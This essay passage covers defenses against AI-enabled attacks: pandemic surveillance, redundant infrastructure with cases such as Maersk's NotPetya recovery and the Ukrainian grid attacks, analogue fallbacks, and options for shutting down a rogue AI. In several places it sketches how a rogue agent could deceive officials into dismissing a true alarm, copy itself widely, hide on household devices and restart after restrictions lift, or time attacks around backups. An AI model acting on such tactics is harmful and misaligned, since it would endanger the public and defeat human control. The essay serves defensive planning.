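A far-UVC lamp inactivates germs whether or not anyone knows about an attack. Surveillance only produces a warning, which someone then has to believe, act on and persuade the public to take seriously. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on January 11, 2020, but the United States did not declare a national emergency until March 13, about nine weeks later. Infections that doubled every week would grow roughly 500-fold in that time.

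False alarms make officials slower to act. If 27 sites each test one sample a week, and 1% of samples raise a false alarm, the network produces 14 false alarms a year. If a dangerous new virus appears once a decade, only about one alarm in 140 is real. If a second laboratory with a 1% error rate rechecked each alarm, false alarms would fall to one every seven years, and about two in five confirmed alarms would be real. But confirmation takes time, and the second laboratory helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first round's.

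An AI agent could exploit that hesitation without interfering with any sample, for example by persuading officials that a true alarm was a mistake. Buterin's defenses against the AI in AI 2027 depend on the AI not controlling public information, and surveillance depends on this more than any other part of his plan. Automation shortens the delay but gives an intruder more software to attack. Health agencies can reduce both risks by keeping part of every sample frozen, having a second team analyze it on separate computers, and agreeing beforehand which findings will trigger which measures, since an existing rule is harder to argue away during a crisis.

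Protective measures also have to be ready before a warning comes. Esvelt wants essential workers to have protective equipment good enough for them to keep working during a pandemic. Without such preparations, even a very early warning might not help protect people.

### Other routes, several outbreaks and empty ceilings

Far-UVC mainly defends against germs that spread through indoor air. It does not stop germs spread by food, water or insects. It can reduce germs on surfaces, though less reliably. *Efficacy of continuous UV-C222 exposure of Candida auris, methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus* reports reductions of 75% to 99.7% in hospital rooms after 24 hours, depending on the germ and the conditions. An attacker who can switch routes could avoid the lamps, so food inspection, water treatment and hospital hygiene still matter.

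Esvelt also considers someone releasing many pandemic viruses at once. Lamps and filters would work against all of them, and one sequencing run can find several. Vaccines, tests and treatments usually have to be specific to each virus, so needing them for so many viruses would overstretch the response. This is a strong reason to prefer general protection, though patients infected with different viruses would still compete for the same hospital beds.

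Hardly any buildings have far-UVC lamps, which is the most serious gap at present. A lamp protects only the room it is in, and only when it is on. Even during the Danish trial, the researchers found a few lamps unplugged.

### Trials that would settle how well they work

Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) describes Blueprint Biosecurity's research plan, which follows the stages of testing a drug. Researchers would first find the necessary doses and check for biological and chemical side effects, then run large trials that randomize whole groups of people. One such trial, whose protocol is published as *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, randomly assigns units within Canadian care homes to far-UVC lamps or to identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light, and compares respiratory infections over three years.

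A trial's size will matter as much as its design. If infections were independent of one another, a trial would need about 65 infections in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% reduction, and about 2,800 to have the same chance of detecting a 10% reduction. Real trials need more because residents of a home infect each other. The Australian comparison had 475 infections, too few to detect a 10% reduction reliably. The French researchers planned for a 50% reduction, so if their trial finds no clear effect, a smaller but useful effect will still be possible.

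Nursing homes are convenient places to test far-UVC lamps because their residents are vulnerable and stay in one place, but lamps that work well there might fail against a germ that spreads much faster than seasonal influenza. Trials in schools and offices could vary the amount of light and cover nearly every shared room, to show how much protection is lost when only some rooms have lamps. Researchers should also measure ozone throughout these trials.

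Surveillance needs a different kind of test, because nobody can release a new virus to test it. *NAO Updates, January 2025* reports that testing untargeted sequencing with a harmless genetic tracer in the sewers would require prohibitively large quantities of the tracer. Organizers could instead add the sequence of an invented virus to the data from real samples, without telling the analysts. They would record when the software flagged it, when the analysts believed it was real and when a health official made a decision. They could then repeat the exercise with a team that tries to convince the officials that the alarm is false, to test whether the institutions can withstand deception as well as delay.

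## Can redundant infrastructure absorb an attack by an AI?

Redundancy limits the harm after other defenses have failed, because a service with more than one way to operate can lose one and keep running. For example, a hospital with its own generator can keep treating patients when the mains power fails.

| Measure | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Other power lines, pumps or servers take over the load | Several parts fail at once |
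| Offline backups | Staff restore data from a copy that no network can reach | The copy is old, or contains the same malware |
| Manual operation | Workers move valves and switches by hand | Too few people know how |
| Islanding | Part of a grid separates from the rest and runs on its own generators | Demand exceeds what those generators can supply |
| Black start | Operators restart a dead grid, beginning with power stations that need no outside electricity | Communications fail, or the attacker strikes again |
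| Stocks | Food, fuel and medicine last until deliveries resume | The disruption lasts longer than the stocks |

Grid operators usually plan to survive the loss of any single large component. That is suitable for accidents, which seldom hit several components at once, but an attacker can deliberately target several together.

Backups also depend on one another. A hospital with four days of diesel needs a delivery to get through a ten-day blackout, but the depot may need electricity to pump the fuel. If the hospital cuts its consumption to 40% of normal, the diesel lasts ten days. Cutting that much is easier if staff have already decided which wards can go without power.

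### Two backups with the same flaw

Suppose a water company has two backup controllers, each with a 10% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both controllers fail 1% of the time. But a common-cause failure could disable both, for example if they run the same software or draw power from the same cable. If a fifth of each controller's failures have a shared cause, that cause disables both 2% of the time, and each controller also fails independently 8% of the time. The chance of losing both is then 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08, or about 2.6%.

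| Backups | Share of failures in common | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two, fully independent | None | 1% |
| Two of the same design | One fifth | 2.6% |
| Three of the same design | One fifth | 2.1% |
| Two of different designs | One fiftieth | 1.2% |

Adding more copies of the same design can't reduce the chance of losing every controller below 2%, but adding a second design reduces it to 1.2%. Using different designs matters even more against an attacker who looks for a shared flaw. If whatever disables one controller also disables the other, the chance of losing both rises towards 10%, and an attacker who can trigger the flaw at will could push it higher.

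Diversity makes more work for the company, which has to train staff on two systems, stock two sets of spare parts and install two sets of updates. It can also make secrets harder to keep, because a thief needs to break into only one of two systems that hold the same data, whereas an attacker has to defeat both to stop the water.

### How Maersk recovered from NotPetya

The NotPetya worm reached the shipping company Maersk's network in June 2017. It infected 55,000 user devices and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, according to Adam Banks, then the company's technology chief, as quoted in Computer Weekly.

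Maersk's Windows computers relied on Active Directory, the system that records who may log in to what. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, about 150 servers held copies of it and continually updated one another, so that each could back up the rest. NotPetya wiped all of them except one, which a power cut had taken offline. Greenberg places that server in Ghana, while Banks puts it in Lagos, Nigeria, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). Having about 150 servers of the same design did not protect the data, which survived only because one of them happened to be disconnected.

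Diversity protected other Maersk systems. The worm attacked Windows, so it did not infect the company's Linux machines, its mainframes or the network that stored its data. Maersk could therefore restore files from backups, although the index to those backups was on an infected server. Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* reports that the security chief later concluded that online backups offer no guarantee, and that a company must keep backups offline and regularly show that they work.

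Meanwhile, staff kept cargo moving by hand, improvising with Twitter, WhatsApp and Post-it notes (Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million*, 2017). Volume fell by only about 20%, according to Shepherd in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. In the same article, the company's chairman said staff had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, which would normally take six months. Banks' timeline, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Maersk’s Adam Banks Reflects on NotPetya Response and Recovery*, mentions only 2,000 laptops by the ninth day, so the ten-day figure may fit the core systems better than every employee's computer. The attack reduced profit by $250 million to $300 million, but Maersk expected no further effect by the last quarter of the year (Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After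 Booking Impairment Charge*).

Maersk's recovery is an encouraging sign that a single company can survive an attack when the systems around it still work. WhatsApp ran on servers that NotPetya had not touched, and Maersk could hire outside specialists. If an AI attacked every large shipping company and the phone networks in the same week, they would all need the same engineers and spare computers, and their staff would struggle to reach one another.

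### Restoring electricity by hand

On December 23, 2015, hackers took control of operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and switched off about 30 substations, leaving around 225,000 customers without power. They also attacked the means of recovery by wiping computers, corrupting the devices that relay commands to substations, cutting the backup power at control centers and flooding a call center with calls. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, which restored power within about six hours. Some control centers were still not fully working two months later.

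A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time malware sent the commands to the switches, and engineers again restored power manually. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents, so that hurriedly reconnecting the power might destroy the equipment. A programming error kept this from working. An attacker can therefore target manual operation too, and a capable AI agent might not make the same error.

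Both attacks left most of the country's grid running. Restarting a grid that has shut down completely is harder because most power stations need electricity to run their pumps and controls. Operators begin with a few stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric ones, and use them to start others. They reconnect customers in small blocks because too much demand at once would shut the stations down again.

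Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after an accidental blackout on April 28, 2025. Voltage rose too high, and generators that were supposed to back one another up disconnected for that same reason. Mobile networks gradually failed during the day as the batteries at their masts ran out. With help from French and Moroccan power lines, operators restored the main Spanish grid in under 16 hours and the Portuguese one in about 12. Nobody was trying to interrupt the restart, and France and Morocco had power to spare. An attack that also disabled those countries' grids would have removed some of that help.

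Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania tested islanding in February 2025. They disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grid, ran their own for about a day, and then joined the rest of Europe's. Undersea cables to the Nordic countries were available to help. The test shows that three small countries can run a separate grid after years of preparation, but it doesn't show that they could do it without warning.

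### Analogue fallback against military agents

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) expect states to build agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own, and to aim them at electricity, fuel and water. If one of these agents escaped its operators and copied itself widely, defenders would need to keep essential services running while copies remained.

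Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks so that an agent in a water plant's controls cannot reach the power supply. Each plant should be able to fall back on local human control. They also want paper or other non-digital copies of critical records, manual signaling, and recovery plans that work without the compromised network. Operators should keep the ability to run everything by hand, though they need not do so every day.

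A fallback that exists only on certain days protects much less against an attacker who can find out the schedule, as one of their own examples shows. An agent ordered to disrupt an election steals internal documents, learns that officials print the voter rolls a week before the vote, and wipes the servers and their backups the day before the printing. Printing the rolls every month would limit the loss to a few weeks of changes.

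Skeptics doubt that such an agent could survive unsupervised, because AI systems still mishandle unexpected situations. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, since they follow published rules, and that simple worms have caused billions of dollars of damage without adapting. They admit that spreading one model over distant machines would slow the agent down. But analogue fallbacks would be useful even if their forecast is wrong, because the same switches and paper records would help after a worm or a storm. Much of their advice is old, and they blame the failure to follow it on cost, complexity and misplaced confidence in digital safeguards.

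### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) builds on RAND research into physical and mathematical limits that would constrain even a superintelligence. He argues that people do not have to outsmart such a system if taking control would require something it cannot do. He gives two examples, which he says experts would need to develop in much more detail.

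The first is a robot that stops working unless it regularly receives cryptographic permission from people. An office could sign a dated message each day with a secret key kept offline, and a chip in the robot would cut power to the motors if no valid message arrived. If forging a signature takes 2^128 guesses, an attacker making a billion billion guesses a second would need about ten trillion years. This assumes that no shortcut exists, which mathematicians have tested for decades but not proved. An attacker would more likely steal the key, deceive the people who sign, or build robots without the chip. Buterin's proposal for weekly approval of AI chips has the same strengths and weaknesses.

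Gruetzemacher's other example is a physical switch, which no software can override, for quickly shutting down large power stations. Restarting them would take two people, each proving their identity on site. The switch would be useful for containing an AI that needs electricity, but it could also help an AI trying to cause a blackout, since the AI would only have to trick someone into using it. Requiring two people to agree to the shutdown would reduce that danger but slow the response.

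These safeguards push an attacker away from reliable methods and towards ones that might fail, such as persuading people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that infrastructure that could withstand a superintelligence would also withstand a rogue state or a company using an obedient one, and that even openly released models would no longer threaten human survival.

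### Shutting down the machines a rogue agent uses

Defenders can also disable a rogue agent by cutting off the networks, data centers or electricity it runs on. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options with potentially worldwide reach that the United States might use alone and at short notice.

| Option | Main obstacle | Collateral damage |
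|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Buildings shield computers, and the effect is hard to predict | Widespread loss of power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | Many independent operators and alternative routes | Disrupts finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial systems |
| AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computers, or hunt and delete it | Nobody has built one that would clearly work | Less direct damage, but people might lose control of the tool too |

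Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. The pulse would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it, who need electricity and communications too. If the AI had shielded machines or backups, using the pulse could leave humanity worse off.

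An internet shutdown would be less destructive, but Vermeer doubts it would be complete. Twelve organizations, nine with headquarters in the United States, run the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. If all 13 servers were shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private cables would remain. Disconnecting them might still hinder an AI that has spread its model across distant machines, because those machines need fast connections to each other.

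He concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. He deliberately left local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, out of this assessment. Where defenders can identify specific targets, he expects such measures to do less collateral damage than a nuclear pulse.

### Making a shutdown affordable

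Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much damage they would cause. Responses in the lowest class affect at most one data center. Those in the middle restrict networks, groups of data centers or robots, and those in the highest shut down critical infrastructure such as power. He warns that the highest class could harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. Governments should therefore use each class only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the response would cause.

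Suppose that shutting down a country's networks would cost $300 billion and would stop an attack that would otherwise do $2 trillion of damage. Officials who compare only these costs should order the shutdown if they think the alarm is at least 15% likely to be real. If essential services can run without the networks, and the cost falls to $50 billion, the threshold drops to 2.5%. Both thresholds would double if the shutdown had only a 50% chance of stopping the attack. Redundancy lets officials act earlier and on weaker evidence, which matters against an agent that spreads quickly.

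Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He says no state has acted on their work, though. He also mentions medicine, and natural gas supplies in cold countries during winter.

Stockpiles determine how long a shutdown can last as well as whether to begin one. An agent might hide copies of itself on household devices, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the agent when restrictions end. Defenders would have to find those copies, or replace the equipment, before reconnecting. If that takes 60 days and the country has supplies for 20, it will have to reconnect before the work is finished. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework omits the international coordination such a response would require. Without that coordination, an agent could wait on computers in a country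 that never shut down.

He also expects credible shutdown plans to deter some AIs, though this could only work on those with something to lose.

### Depending on AI to run the backup

Ukraine's engineers could restore power by hand because they still had manual switches and crews who knew how to use them. Kim Zetter noted in *Wired* in 2016 that many American utilities lacked manual backups and might have recovered more slowly. Automation usually makes a grid cheaper and more reliable in normal operation, so each decision to replace a manual control can look sensible.

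AI could further reduce a utility's ability to run its equipment by hand, because it could replace the people who make decisions as well as those who turn switches. Suppose a utility has 300 substations and needs two people at each, in four shifts, to run them by hand. That takes 2,400 trained workers. If AI lets the utility employ only 600, it can staff only 75 substations in an emergency. The other 225 would have nobody to operate them, even if their equipment still worked.

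Gruetzemacher calls the gradual version of this "slow capture", in which people depend on AI for years, lose the skills to do without it, and find that they can no longer switch it off. Slow capture requires no attack, and it makes every shutdown option more disruptive because turning off the AI then turns off the service too.

A backup can also share the main system's weakness. If a utility uses one copy of an AI model to run its grid and another copy to plan the recovery, a single manipulation might mislead both. It might also mislead a different model with similar training. Simple equipment that works without AI, and staff who practice using it, would be a more independent backup.

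### An exercise that would test the fallback

Governments already rehearse the decisions they would make during an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants acted as senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who was responsible emerged as a central need. Discussions like this can expose disagreements over who may order a shutdown, but they cannot test whether equipment such as a generator will start.

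DARPA came closer to a physical test in 2018, when engineers on Plum Island, off New York, tried to restart an isolated grid after a total blackout while a team of hackers interfered. A similar exercise for AI could disconnect one region's power distributor, waterworks and hospital from outside networks and switch off all their AI tools for 72 hours. Staff would know an exercise was coming but not when. A team with its own AI agent would study the recovery plans and choose the worst moment to begin, then attack replicas of the control systems while staff restored them. Organizers would keep the normal systems ready in case a patient or the water supply was at risk.

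Exercises would measure how much of each service continued, how long restoration took, and which supposedly separate backups failed together. A few successful tests would be weak evidence of reliability, since a generator would have to start about 300 times in a row to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. Small parts of the system therefore need frequent tests, with the full exercise perhaps once a year.

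A utility could test whether reliance on AI is weakening its crews' ability to operate manually by randomly choosing half of them to practice every three months and comparing the two groups at each annual exercise. If only the crews without practice got slower each year, the utility would know how quickly the skill fades and how much practice it takes to keep it.
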